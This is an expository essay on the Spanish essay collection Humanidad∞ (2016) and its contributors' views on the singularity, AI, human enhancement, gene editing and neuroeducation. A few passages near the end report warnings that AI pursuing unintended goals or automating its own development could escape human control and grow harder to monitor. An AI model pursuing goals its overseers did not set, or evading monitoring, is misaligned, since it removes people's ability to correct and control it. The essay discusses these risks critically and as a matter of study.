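# Humanidad∞ (2016): Albert Cortina and Miquel-Àngel Serra's collection on the ethics of emerging technologies

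## What is Humanidad∞, and how does it extend the 2015 volume?

*Humanidad∞. Desafíos éticos de las tecnologías emergentes* ("Infinite humanity: ethical challenges of emerging technologies") is a collection of essays in Spanish about how new technology might change human beings and which of those changes people ought to accept. Some writers spell the title out as *Humanidad infinita*. The Madrid publisher Ediciones Internacionales Universitarias released it in 2016. Its eleven chapters cover artificial intelligence (AI), altering the human body and using brain science in teaching. The editors, Albert Cortina and Miquel-Àngel Serra, made two other books together, one in 2015 and one in 2016.

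Both editors came to the subject from outside AI. Cortina is a lawyer and urban planner who runs a practice called DTUM near Barcelona. *No sabemos qué es el bien común* (Zanón, 2017), an interview with him in the business daily *Expansión*, lists Barcelona's metropolitan plan and Catalonia's landscape law among his projects. His profession shows in his first article on the subject, which turns halfway through from cybernetic implants to the "smart city" and the systems that might run it. Serra, a biologist, gives his fields as environmental toxicology, neuroscience and bioethics in *Human Enhancement and Functional Diversity*. When the books came out, he managed research at a neuropharmacology laboratory of Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Before that, he spent more than fourteen years at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy.

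### The terms

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as disease, ageing and death. In *Transhumanismo y singularidad tecnológica*, his lecture for the summer course that led to the book, Albert Cortina (cited here as Cortina Ramos, 2015) traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed it in 1957. He turns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom for a formal definition, and in his rendering the movement affirms a "moral duty" to improve the physical and cognitive capacities of the species. That claim is stronger, and easier to object to, than the wording Amor Pan (2017) quotes in *Eugenesia 2.0*, under which transhumanists hold only that such improvement is possible and desirable.

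Cortina uses "transhuman" to mean a person in transition, to whom technology has given some capacities above the normal. A posthuman would exceed present humans so far that nobody could confuse the two.

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which progress in AI changes society beyond anything that people before it could have foreseen. The editors take the prediction from Ray Kurzweil, an engineer at Google, who expects human and machine intelligence to merge. In 2013 Cortina summarised Kurzweil's view without qualification, writing that the singularity "will be" an event some years off. Cortina and Serra (2016), in *Humanidad Infinita*, repeat the sentence more cautiously, opening it with "according to the transhumanist movement". They add a second cause besides AI, the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC).

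The editors never quite settle on one definition of human enhancement (*mejoramiento humano*), broadly the use of science or technology to improve human capacities. Cortina Ramos quotes a 2012 workshop of STOA, the European Parliament's technology assessment unit, which defined enhancement as any modification that aims to improve an individual's performance through a scientific or technological intervention in the body. This definition covers both temporary and permanent changes and deliberately leaves out any aim of improving the species. Cortina finds it too narrow because it measures a person by performance. He prefers "perfecting the human project", which is a fuller ideal but a much vaguer test. He took the phrase from the conclusions of a 2013 workshop at the Cistercian monastery of Poblet, in Catalonia.

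In El País (2016), the editors added the condition that enhancement must boost the healthy rather than cure the sick. A cochlear implant for a deaf person could count as enhancement under STOA's definition, but not under this one.

### From two articles to a book of comments

The Barcelona daily *La Vanguardia* has a section called "Temas de debate" in which two experts answer the same question. On 29 September 2013 the question was "Humans or posthumans?" Cortina wrote about the singularity and ended by calling for limits on the new technologies. Serra wrote about enhancement and warned that it could end the species. The two articles and short biographies of Cortina and Serra take up six pages of the book that resulted from them.

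Cortina and Serra then coordinated the continuing discussion on the newspaper's website for twelve months. The Barcelona publisher Fragmenta released the result, *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* (Cortina and Serra, 2015), in March 2015. The book reprints the two articles, followed by comments from 213 participants and a list of questions for further debate. The comments fill about 450 of its 526 pages. Ruiz (2015), in *Nuevos delirios a la sombra de la tecnología*, counted 223 comments, followed by 51 keywords with 250 questions attached.

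The comments vary greatly in length and kind. Salvador Simó, an occupational therapist, wrote that before people aspire to live forever, they should prevent the deaths of the fifty thousand who, by his figure, die each day amid general indifference. Jaume Busquets, a geographer, responded to Cortina's claim that love and altruism are the key mechanisms of human evolution by pointing out that hatred and selfishness are also part of human nature. Other contributors mainly praised the articles.

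Ruiz, a philosopher, thought the move from web to paper was original, but found the reading repetitive at times because contributors often repeated one another's points. In her summary, the most common worries included a widening gap between rich and poor and the question of who would decide how far to go. She also reported that nobody used catastrophist language, but the fourth comment in the volume ends by telling readers that "they" are going to try to confiscate their freedom.

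Ruiz lists the participants as architects, biologists, philosophers, physicists, lawyers, nurses and artists, and says they include Buddhists, Catholics, Jews, Muslims, Sufis, Bahá'ís and non-believers. Màrius Carol, then the newspaper's director, wrote in his foreword that most were recognised voices in their fields. Xavier Vilella repeated this in Temes d'Avui (2017), a Catalan magazine of theology and current questions.

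The contributors came from a wide but limited circle. In *Un món nou, una humanitat nova?* (2014), the physicist David Jou credited the two articles with stimulating the debate on transhumanism in Catalonia. He described the sequel as a request for the opinions of a couple of hundred people over the internet, which suggests that the editors sought out at least some of their contributors. Of the first nine, two were architects and one was a geographer who had worked on landscape policy, so all three came from Cortina's own profession or a related one. The volume records what educated and mostly sympathetic readers thought, so it can't be treated as a poll.

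### The Santander course and the new book

For the next book, the editors drew on lecturers instead of readers. From 2 to 4 September 2015, they directed a summer course at the Universidad Internacional Menéndez Pelayo (UIMP), in the Palacio de la Magdalena in Santander. They devoted one day to the singularity, one to human enhancement and a morning to neuroeducation, which bases teaching methods on what is known about how the brain learns. Each day ended with a debate. The Fundación Tatiana Pérez de Guzmán el Bueno, which supports neuroscience research, sponsored the course.

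The heads of the two institutions behind the course wrote the book's two forewords: Teodoro Sánchez-Ávila, president of the foundation's board, and César Nombela, rector of the UIMP. Nombela writes that a debate this important leaves no room for neutral positions, and he bases his own position on human dignity.

| Part | Author | Discipline | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Singularity | Albert Cortina | Law, urban planning | Transhumanism and its aims |
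| | Ramón López de Mántaras | Physics, AI research | Present and future of AI |
| | Eduardo Fernández | Telecommunications engineering, business | An AI "explosion" and a new economic sector |
| | Francesc Torralba | Philosophy, theology | Posthumanism and human identity |
| II. Enhancement | Miquel-Àngel Serra | Biology | Enhancement technologies, existing and hypothetical |
| | Nicolás Jouve | Genetics | From eugenics to enhancement |
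| | Elena Postigo | Philosophy, bioethics | Human nature and bioethical problems |
| III. Neuroeducation | José Ignacio Murillo | Philosophy | Neuroeducation and *paideia*, the Greek idea of education |
| | Francisco Mora | Medicine, philosophy | What neuroeducation is |
| | Jon Andoni Duñabeitia, Yuriem Fernández | Psychology | Bilingualism through life |
| | Fabricio Ballarini | Biology | From laboratory to classroom |

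The three parts are almost equal in length, at a little over a hundred pages each, but the chapters vary. The editors wrote the two longest, which together take up more than a quarter of the pages given to chapters. López de Mántaras, who directed Spain's AI research institute in Barcelona and is the only AI researcher in the book, has eighteen pages.

The book does not match the course exactly. The programme, UIMP's *Singularidad Tecnológica, Mejoramiento Humano y Neuroeducación* (2015), lists a lecture on the present state and prospects of synthetic life by Ricard Solé, a biologist and physicist at Pompeu Fabra. The editors could not include it, and they refer readers to the university's website without giving a reason. Its absence weakens Part II, because Solé would have been the only contributor to discuss building living systems from scratch.

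They also added a paper by Ballarini, a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, who could not present it in Santander because of academic commitments. Yuriem Fernández, who was also not on the programme, joined Duñabeitia as co-author. Several titles changed between lecture and chapter. Mora's went from the claim that one can learn only what one loves to the question of what neuroeducation is.

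### What changed between the two volumes

Humanidad∞ offers more expertise than the 2015 volume but a narrower range of contributors, with a dozen academics and professionals in place of more than two hundred people. Comments in the 2015 volume average about two pages, which is enough to state an opinion. A chapter of twenty or forty pages has room to explain how a technology works and discuss evidence.

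The editors added only one large theme, neuroeducation, to the two named in the earlier book's subtitle, the singularity and enhancement. They connect it to the other two rather loosely, by asking in the introduction whether it will be an essential element of humanity's new "evolutionary paradigm", and they do not answer the question.

Cortina and Serra's own framing hardly changed. The first pages of the introduction to *Humanidad∞* repeat the course programme nearly word for word, and much of the epilogue's last paragraph had already appeared in El País on 3 January 2016. In the newspaper, they urged society to take notice of transhumanist aspirations whether or not these were illusory. In the epilogue they added that the book contains a diversity of opinions on the point, and this small insertion marks the difference between the two volumes. The disagreement in *Humanidad∞* is among people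 with some technical standing, which gives readers of the first volume a reason to read the second.

Cortina Ramos and Serra (2016) then narrowed the subject in *Singulares* to the ethics of the same technologies for people with functional diversity, a Spanish term for disability seen as a difference in ability. The book has the same publisher and the same foundation's name on the cover. Herranz González, writing in *Publicaciones destacadas*, a column in a bulletin of the Spanish social services agency Imserso, says it moves from enhancement in general to aids for physical and sensory disabilities, then to intellectual disability, and ends with projects already under way. The editors had shown an interest in disability before, when the royalties of the 2015 volume went to a foundation that supports people with intellectual disabilities.

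Zanón calls the three books a trilogy but introduces Cortina as coordinator of the first. That book seems to have had the widest reach, and Serra cites a third edition from 2021. *Humanidad∞* received its own notice, about a page by Vilella, in the same issue of Temes d'Avui. The notice was hardly independent, because five of the book's contributors, including both editors, wrote articles for that issue.

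Only the table of contents, Nombela's prologue, and the editors' introduction and epilogue to *Humanidad∞* are openly available online. Cortina's course paper of the same title as his chapter is a close substitute for it. Any account of the other ten chapters written without the printed book has to rely on the editors' summaries, most of which are a few sentences long, and on the contributors' other writing.

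In places, Cortina and Serra's introduction may describe the lectures they heard in Santander more closely than the chapters they printed. The editors introduce Torralba's chapter as an inquiry into whether transhumanism is a philosophy, an ideology or a new religion. That was the title of his lecture, while the chapter's title refers to deconstructing posthumanism. They also use the title of Duñabeitia's lecture to introduce the chapter on bilingualism, describing it as a plan to change education through cognitive neuroscience.

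## What do its authors say about artificial intelligence and the singularity?

*Humanidad∞* contains conflicting views on whether the singularity will happen. Eduardo Fernández, an engineer and entrepreneur in Silicon Valley, is sure it will. Ramón López de Mántaras, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, doubts it. Cortina mostly reports what transhumanists expect and asks what would become of people if those expectations came true.

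### Cortina's three aims

Cortina Ramos organizes his course paper around three transhumanist aims and an advocate of each: superintelligence (Ray Kurzweil), superlongevity (the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey) and superwellbeing (the philosopher David Pearce). He describes each aim at length, often in transhumanists' own words, and responds mostly by quoting the 2015 volume. It can be hard to tell how much of either side he accepts.

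The argument for superintelligence starts with the growth of computing power. In July 2015 the United States launched a programme to build a computer capable of a billion billion calculations per second, and Cortina cites an engineer's remark that the most powerful computer of 1993 was equivalent to an iPad 4. Transhumanists infer that growth on this scale will eventually produce an artificial intelligence, perhaps even a conscious one. Brains can't keep up, because nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres per second at most and electronics is millions of times faster. Transhumanists therefore propose merging with the machines. Tiny robots would scan the brain from inside, back up its contents and reinstall them on faster hardware.

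The inference from speed to intelligence is weak, because a faster computer only runs a program sooner, and this doesn't show which program would amount to understanding. Cortina does not pursue this objection and turns instead to Jordi Pigem, a philosopher of science, who called artificial intelligence an oxymoron in the 2015 volume because machines "do not think, they only calculate". Pigem takes his reason from Henri Bergson, who held that the calculating intellect is skilful with inert things and clumsy with living ones. He then contrasts a universe that is basically dead with one that is basically alive, and holds that true intelligence can grasp that consciousness underlies reality. This gives readers who don't share his metaphysics little reason to accept his claim about machines. Pigem also doesn't describe anything a machine could do that would count as thinking, so no achievement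 could prove him wrong.

Cortina is less certain. He writes that perhaps no non-biological computer will ever be conscious, but "who knows?" He then asks what would happen if an AI's goals came to differ from ours. In reply he only mentions an open letter published in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, based in Boston. Its signatories included Stephen Hawking, Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk. The letter drew on a list of research priorities first drafted by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, and it combined praise for AI's benefits with a call to study its safety. Cortina gives all this one paragraph before moving on to ageing. The subject deserves more attention, because a machine can pursue the wrong goal whether or not it is conscious, so the danger would remain even if Pigem is right about thinking.

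On superlongevity, de Grey argues that ageing causes most fatal disease in the West and that medicine treats it as inevitable. His programme, SENS, would repair, replace or neutralise the damage metabolism does to the body often enough to keep total damage at a young person's level, without redesigning metabolism itself. Cortina hardly discusses whether this could work. His doubts are about who would own the treatments, whether only an elite would get them, how the planet would feed everyone and how long people would have to work. He also wonders whether so long a life would be boring. Transhumanists reply with another speculation, that the robots keeping people healthy would also enlarge their minds.

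Pearce wants to abolish suffering. He argues that natural selection shaped people to survive and pass on their genes, not to be happy. Since every child's genetic makeup is a matter of chance, he thinks parents should improve the odds, and he asks who would choose a high chance of chronic depression for a son or daughter. Cortina cites Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler's forecast that technology could bring abundance to everyone within a generation. He finds such talk remote and even outlandish in a time of war and refugees, though also hopeful. He suggests instead that people find happiness in altruism and sharing, and he doubts that they will find it in virtual worlds. This doesn't really answer Pearce's argument, since a parent can agree about altruism and still want to spare a child from depression.

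### The 2045 Initiative

Most of these promises have no deadline, but the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov's 2045 Initiative has a timetable, which Cortina Ramos reports in detail.

| Period | What the Initiative promised |
|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | Affordable android "avatars" in wide use, controlled through a brain–computer interface |
| 2020–2025 | Life support for a human brain linked to a robot, for people whose bodies have failed |
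| 2030–2035 | A computer model of the brain and consciousness, then the transfer of a person into an artificial carrier |
| 2045 | New bodies far beyond human ability, including holographic ones |

The first two deadlines have passed and neither product exists. People had controlled robots with their brains before Cortina gave his lecture, but on a much smaller scale. Hochberg and colleagues (2012), in *Reach and grasp by people with tetraplegia using a neurally controlled robotic arm*, reported that two paralysed people with electrodes implanted in their brains used a robotic arm to reach and grasp, and one used it to drink coffee from a bottle. Implants have improved since then, but they still require brain surgery, and the robotic arm in the trial was far from an affordable android.

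The second promise was even further off. Nobody has kept a human brain alive outside the body and connected it to a robot. *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours post-mortem* (Vrselja et al., 2019) describes pumping a blood substitute through pigs' brains four hours after death. Some cells resumed their functions, but the researchers saw none of the coordinated electrical activity that goes with awareness.

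"Science fiction? Perhaps," Cortina comments, but he adds that transhumanists take the programme very seriously. He closes by asking what kind of immortality this would be. The Jesuit anthropologist Xavier Melloni, whom he quotes, distinguishes lasting for a very long time from being immortal. The distinction is sound, but Cortina does not ask whether any stage was feasible in five years, although the first was due to begin in the year he was speaking. An estimate of whether the machine could be built would have been more useful to a reader in 2015.

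### López de Mántaras on common sense and the body

López de Mántaras asks what machines can do. In their epilogue, Cortina and Serra say that he considers strong AI still distant, wants research to move towards integrated systems, doubts the singularity and favours limits. He argues for all of these views in *Towards artificial intelligence* (López de Mántaras, 2018), published two years after the book.

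López de Mántaras starts from a hypothesis of the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They proposed that anything that can store, combine and transform symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for intelligent action, whether it is made of circuits or neurons. López de Mántaras regards AI as the science that tests this hypothesis.

He then takes up the philosopher John Searle's 1980 distinction between strong AI, which would be a mind, and weak AI, which only carries out tasks. He adds that a strong AI would have to be general, meaning able to deal with problems of every kind, but a general AI would not need to have a mind. In 2018 he thought that nobody had built a general or a strong AI. A program that played chess at master level could not apply that ability to draughts, as a human chess player can.

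He attributes this to machines' lack of common sense. Over sixty years, AI researchers had managed to get machines to do what once looked hardest, such as diagnosing diseases and playing chess, but not to understand the deep meaning of a sentence or a visual scene. People understand these because they know an enormous number of obvious things. López de Mántaras gives some examples in *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?*, a set of slides from 2024. Children are born years after their parents. To move an object tied to a rope, you pull the rope rather than push it. If somebody pricks an apple with a needle and afterwards "it" has a hole, the hole is in the apple.

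López de Mántaras argues that common sense comes from dealing with the world. A program without a body receives only descriptions that somebody else has encoded, which mean nothing to it, whereas a robot could connect its symbols to what its sensors pick up. He takes the idea from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI researchers to alchemists in 1965 but later allowed that a machine with a body might succeed. López de Mántaras therefore calls for integrated systems that combine perception, representation, reasoning, action and learning.

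The weak point is the assumption that anything with common sense must get it the way people do. People also learn a great deal by being told. Someone blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red clashes with pink, and text contains a great deal of information about other people's bodily experience. How much a machine can learn from that text is a question for experiment, and in 2018 the answer was far from clear.

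López de Mántaras's case against the singularity is weaker. He says the artificial neural networks behind recent progress imitate neurons, but 90% of brain cells are glia, which also take part in cognition. He considers networks without glia incomplete, so he sees little basis for predicting a superintelligence within twenty years. The 90% figure is out of date. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain an isometrically scaled-up primate brain* (Azevedo et al., 2009) reports about 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells. More importantly, his objection applies only to people who expect to reach superintelligence by copying the brain. Another method might work, and he insists that artificial intelligence will always differ from ours.

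He supports limits because of that same difference. An intelligence with no human upbringing would be alien to human values and needs, so he agrees with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that no machine should make fully autonomous decisions or give advice that calls for wisdom. According to barcelona.cat's *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, he and the AI researcher Luc Steels were also the driving force behind the Barcelona Declaration, a manifesto for the proper use of AI in Europe.

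### His view of the new language models

Language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text, make these arguments harder to defend. In *Intel·ligència artificial*, López de Mántaras (2022) still held that AI systems had only specific intelligence, and he blamed excessive anthropocentrism for the public's mistaken picture of them. By 2024 he also had experimental evidence.

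The experiment he describes in the 2024 slides tests whether a model reasons or repeats what it has memorized. Researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a series of chess openings and asked whether every move was legal. It got 90% right. They then swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and repeated the question. Someone who understands the rules would need only a little more care, but GPT-4 fell to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. He concluded that it had been recalling familiar openings. The test is fair because both tasks require the same reasoning, and the result is good evidence about GPT-4. But one model's failure can't establish his much broader conclusion that generative AI will not lead to general AI and even moves us away from it.

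In the slides he is more cautious about the role of the body than before. He writes that deep understanding requires a model of the world, then asks whether a machine could learn one without a body. *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?* (López de Mántaras, 2026), a lecture abstract, again argues that a body is important. It also repeats the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase, which he had used in 2024, that today's systems have skills without comprehension.

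OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its executives suggested that the era of artificial general intelligence had begun. López de Mántaras, in *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, called this a marketing strategy to attract investors. He wrote that Astra, however advanced its abilities, works only on linguistic form and has no real connection to meaning. He also pointed to its mixed benchmark results.

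Two of his arguments here are hard to reconcile with the 2018 article. He now writes of a thinking mind, "that is to say", an artificial general intelligence, though he had carefully separated the two ideas there. He also argues that Astra is not general AI partly because its best results depend on extra tools, memory and components based on other techniques, yet in 2018 he expected general AI to come from combining different components. He could reply that he meant components for perception and action in the physical world, which Astra's additions are not. But then being a hybrid would not in itself be evidence that Astra isn't general AI.

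He went further at a briefing for journalists on 18 September. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) quotes him on warnings of human extinction: "There is marketing, there is distraction". He also sees in them an attempt to escape responsibility. He thinks slowing AI down is not enough and wants developers to turn towards systems that are more specific, more transparent and easier to control. His example is AlphaFold, a protein-structure program that brings specific advances. What he wants from AI has changed more than his assessment of it, since in 2018 he described general AI as the field's ultimate objective.

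### Eduardo Fernández's clans and fourth sector

Cortina and Serra describe Fernández, by contrast, as a techno-optimist who is convinced that the singularity will come. His chapter title refers to an "explosion" of artificial intelligence, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good raised in 1965. The idea is that if a machine can design better machines than people can, its successor will be even better at designing the next one, and progress could escape human control.

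The title also refers to a "war of AI clans", and the editors' summary describes a future society in which good and bad versions of AI coexist. This differs from Kurzweil's single merger of human and machine intelligence and is arguably more realistic, since many groups with different purposes are building AI. But "good" and "bad" need defining, because an AI that is bad because criminals direct it calls for different defences from one that is bad because it pursues a goal nobody gave it.

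Fernández makes a bolder economic forecast. He expects a "fourth sector" based on altruism that leaves behind the classical theory of paid work, which the editors associate with Adam Smith. Cortina expresses a milder version of this hope in his pages on the sharing economy, citing a Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that it could grow from about $26 billion to $110 billion. But people who rent out a spare room or a car are paid for it. For machines to free people from paid work, somebody also has to distribute what the machines produce, and the machines' owners have no obvious reason to give it away.

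### The forecasts in late 2026

The editors, Cortina and Serra, made the most clearly successful prediction when they wrote in the epilogue that machines might soon pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a program from a person. The futurist Jordi Serra del Pino, whom Cortina Ramos quotes, believed that a chatbot had already passed it. He based this on a 2014 event where a program posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges.

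Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a much stricter trial, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge held two five-minute text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and then chose the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the real people it competed with. Without that instruction, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

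The forecast therefore came true in under ten years. The study shows that a program can imitate a person in a short chat, and that much depends on the manner it adopts. This fits López de Mántaras's complaint that designers work on rhetoric at the expense of understanding. The study can't show whether GPT-4.5 understood anything, because the judges saw only its words.

Mathematics is a harder test for him. In September 2026, according to SMC Spain, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Some mathematicians accused the company of plagiarism, so it is unclear how many of the ideas were its own. Still, a model can't recite the full solution to an open problem the way GPT-4 may have recited chess openings, so the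 charge of mere recitation, which was fair in 2024, no longer applies to the best work.

The label of specific intelligence no longer fits systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. At the September briefing, López de Mántaras called them general-purpose tools, in contrast to AlphaFold. They can hold a conversation and write software, whereas the chess program he described in 2018 could not apply its skill to draughts. But he had earlier distinguished general AI from AI with a mind, so these abilities don't show that the systems have minds. He can accept that they are very capable and still doubt that they understand. No proof or conversation could count against Pigem's position, which makes it safer than López de Mántaras's but less informative.

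The singularity depends on whether AI can speed up research, above all research on AI. López de Mántaras gave a good cautionary example in 2024. Papers in *Nature* the year before had reported more than two million new materials found with AI and 41 made by an automated laboratory. Critics then found that most of the 41 were misidentified and the rest were already known. This is less of a problem in mathematics because others can check a proof line by line.

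Alberto Fernández (2026), in *¿Hay riesgo de que la superinteligencia escape al control humano?*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's founders, now warn that automating AI development could accelerate an explosion of intelligence that would be hard to control. Good described the same mechanism, and López de Mántaras's point about glial cells doesn't address it. The warning is only about what could happen, and Kurzweil's own date for the singularity is 2045, so Eduardo Fernández's certainty is still premature. But sceptics need better arguments than they had in 2018.

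His other two forecasts have had mixed results. In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, three Spanish experts ask the public to call recent hacks by language models "cybercrimes" and want developers to be legally liable. So harmful and useful AI do coexist, but "clans" describes them poorly because the same general-purpose model can serve either purpose. The altruistic economy has yet to appear. López de Mántaras sees a handful of technology companies whose real aim is to attract investors and raise their market value.

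Cortina's brief question about an AI whose goals differ from ours has held up better than his pages on supercomputers. At SMC Spain's briefing, Nuria Oliver, director of the research centre ELLIS Alicante, said that today's tools can behave dangerously in ways nobody foresaw. López de Mántaras scorns talk of extinction but agrees that the more autonomously a system acts, the harder it can be to determine what it is doing. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its earlier models, and López de Mántaras notes that safety teams at Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute consider this a dangerous step backwards.

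## What do its authors say about changing the body and teaching the brain?

Serra opens the second part of *Humanidad∞* with the book's longest chapter, a survey of the means of human enhancement. The chapter covers genetics, organs, drugs, AI and cognition. According to Cortina and Serra, it includes existing, emerging and hypothetical technologies. In *Presentació del llibre ¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, a speech at the launch of the earlier volume, Serra (2015) had named three kinds of improvement that transhumanists want: genetic, organic and technological.

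Serra's later articles suggest what he would put under each heading. In *El repte de transformar l'ésser humà* (Quadern de les idees, 2019), he says researchers are already investigating gene editing against some cancers and rare diseases. He thinks treatments to improve the minds of old people with degenerative brain disease are still a long way from clinical use, and that copying a brain into a machine is further off, if it ever happens. He considers designing cleverer embryos hypothetical because nobody knows which genes to change.

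### Healing and improper use

In their epilogue, the editors write that these technologies have an immense power to cure and that Serra warns against their "inadequate or spurious" use. Telling the two apart depends on what counts as a cure. In his 2022 article in *Mètode*, Serra repeats the chapter's definition of enhancement as any temporary or permanent improvement of a person's organic or functional traits, by natural or, particularly, artificial means. He adds that enhancement aims to give people a new capability, whether or not they are ill. A treatment, by contrast, deals with a disease.

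The distinction between healing and enhancing works for easy cases, such as a cancer drug or a memory implant for a healthy student. It works less well for a vaccine, which almost everyone calls medicine even though it gives a healthy person a resistance they never had. A notorious gene-editing experiment is also hard to classify. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos to protect them against HIV. The embryos were healthy, so he wasn't curing a disease, but he was trying to prevent one rather than make the children more intelligent. Serra condemns the experiment, but he needs reasons beyond the distinction between healing and enhancing to do so.

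### The case against editing embryos

He says more in the same 2022 article, published six years after the book. He objects to changing the germline, meaning eggs, sperm and early embryos, because descendants inherit those changes.

Some of the objections are technical. Editing can miss some cells, leaving the child with a mixture of edited and unedited tissue. It can cut the genome in the wrong place, or in the right place with unintended effects. A change may interact with other genes and the environment in later generations, when it would be difficult to reverse. Serra points out that women would bear much of the burden, through hormone treatment, egg retrieval and the risks of pregnancy. He therefore agrees with the scientists who met in Napa, California, in January 2015 and called clinical use irresponsible until researchers had settled questions of safety and efficacy and society had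 reached a broad consensus.

These are good reasons to wait, but a safe and popular technique would satisfy the Napa scientists. Serra seems to want a more lasting objection, and he borrows one from the philosopher Ioana Petre, who warns that germline editing could make the human gene pool less diverse and so less healthy. That danger would arise only if a large part of humanity made the same edits, since a few thousand edited children would make no measurable difference to a population of eight billion.

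Serra also argues that enhancement would often fail. He cites Robert Plomin and Sophie von Stumm, who reported that known genetic differences explained 20% of the heritable half of intelligence, or about a tenth of the variation between people. This is a strong objection to anyone promising a genius, because even that tenth is spread over a great many genes with tiny effects. The objection hardly applies to a disease caused by one faulty gene, where someone editing genes would know exactly what to change, and it will weaken as geneticists find more of the relevant differences.

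### The argument from functional diversity

Serra's most distinctive argument starts from people with disabilities. In *Tecnologías emergentes y mejoramiento humano* (2017), the summary of a talk he gave in Barcelona, he proposed that all of society, especially the communities that might be affected, should share in decisions about editing the human genome. The reason, according to the 2022 article, is that people with a genetic condition would be among the first to receive these treatments, and some would accept them while others would not. Serra wants people with these conditions on every ethics and policy panel, a proposal that is hard to dispute and doesn't commit him to a particular view on genome editing.

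He also follows Agustina Palacios and Javier Romañach, who argue for the term "functional diversity", in writing that normality does not exist and everyone is simply different. If enhancement became common, he argues, people without it would be considered disabled, and parents who refused it would seem to be harming their children. He sees the beginnings of this in the elimination of embryos and foetuses with conditions such as Down syndrome, which he thinks increases the stigma on people living with those conditions.

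The prediction about parents is plausible, since expectations do rise with what is available, as they have with smartphones for teenagers. But if there is no normality, it is hard to say what a treatment restores, and Serra needs to address that to distinguish healing from enhancing. He could draw the line at suffering instead, or at what the person concerned asks for. Either test would suit an adult with a spinal injury. But an embryo can't ask for anything, so the second test doesn't help with the case that worries him most.

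### Jouve and the history of eugenics

According to Cortina and Serra's summary, Nicolás Jouve, professor of genetics at the University of Alcalá and a member of Spain's Bioethics Committee at the time of the course, finds "neo-eugenic" ideas in transhumanism and traces them to a recent past of attacks on human life and dignity. Eugenics was the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. In the twentieth century, governments in the United States, Germany, Sweden and elsewhere sterilised people they judged unfit.

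Other Spanish authors agree with him. Amor Pan put "Eugenesia 2.0" in the title of his article on transhumanism, and Pérez-Castells describes a new eugenics made up of abortion on eugenic grounds, embryo selection and gene editing. The two movements are also linked through Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But transhumanism's historical ties to eugenics do not show that it commits the same wrong.

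Transhumanists reply that the old eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. Eugenicists used state power against people who wanted children, whereas the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ defends "procreative liberty", under which parents decide for themselves. The difference is real, because a woman sterilised by court order has suffered something that a couple choosing between embryos has not. An argument that ignores this difference will persuade only people who already agree.

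However, this reply doesn't account for the child. Cobo, in *Transhumanismo y modificación genética prenatal*, disputes Nick Bostrom's claim that enhancement is a liberal project that coerces nobody. Nombela's prologue to *Humanidad∞* cites the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's related argument that people can change their opinions but not their genes, so someone whose parents selected their genes may see much of their own life as the result of another person's decision. In ordinary conception, people don't choose their own genes either, but nobody else chooses them. Habermas's objection is strongest against selecting traits that serve the parents' ambitions, such as musical talent, and much weaker against preventing a fatal childhood disease, which hardly any child would want to have.

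The reply also does not address the combined effect of free choices. If most parents select against the same conditions, fewer people will be born with them, much as the old eugenicists wanted, even without a government order. Whether that is wrong depends on why eugenics was wrong. If it was wrong only because it was forced on people, that objection doesn't apply to parents who choose freely. But Jouve's appeal to dignity suggests it was also wrong because it ranked people by worth, which parents can do too.

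### Germline editing in 2026

Germline editing is still outside accepted medicine. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty that Spain has ratified, allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to alter descendants' genomes. In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy and two other bodies called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. *Desafíos bioéticos de la intervención genética* (2026), a critique of the usual principles of medical ethics, still discusses heritable editing as a possibility.

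Gene editing that descendants do not inherit has moved faster than heritable editing. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which treats sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's own blood stem cells. Serra had recommended this use of editing in 2019.

In *Inteligencias imperfectas*, García Guirao describes a growing supply of embryos selected for their cognitive potential, which already gives parents who want a cleverer child an alternative to gene editing. Serra's warnings about misplaced cuts don't apply to selection, since it changes no genes, but his argument from functional diversity does. That argument has become more relevant than the technical objections that take up more of his article.

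### Why a book on transhumanism turns to schools

Parents also shape their children after birth, mostly without asking their permission, and leave much of the work to schools. This is the best justification for the book's third part. The editors left open whether neuroeducation belongs with the singularity and enhancement, but it would fit Serra's definition, which includes natural means of improvement, because a child who learns to read gains a new capability.

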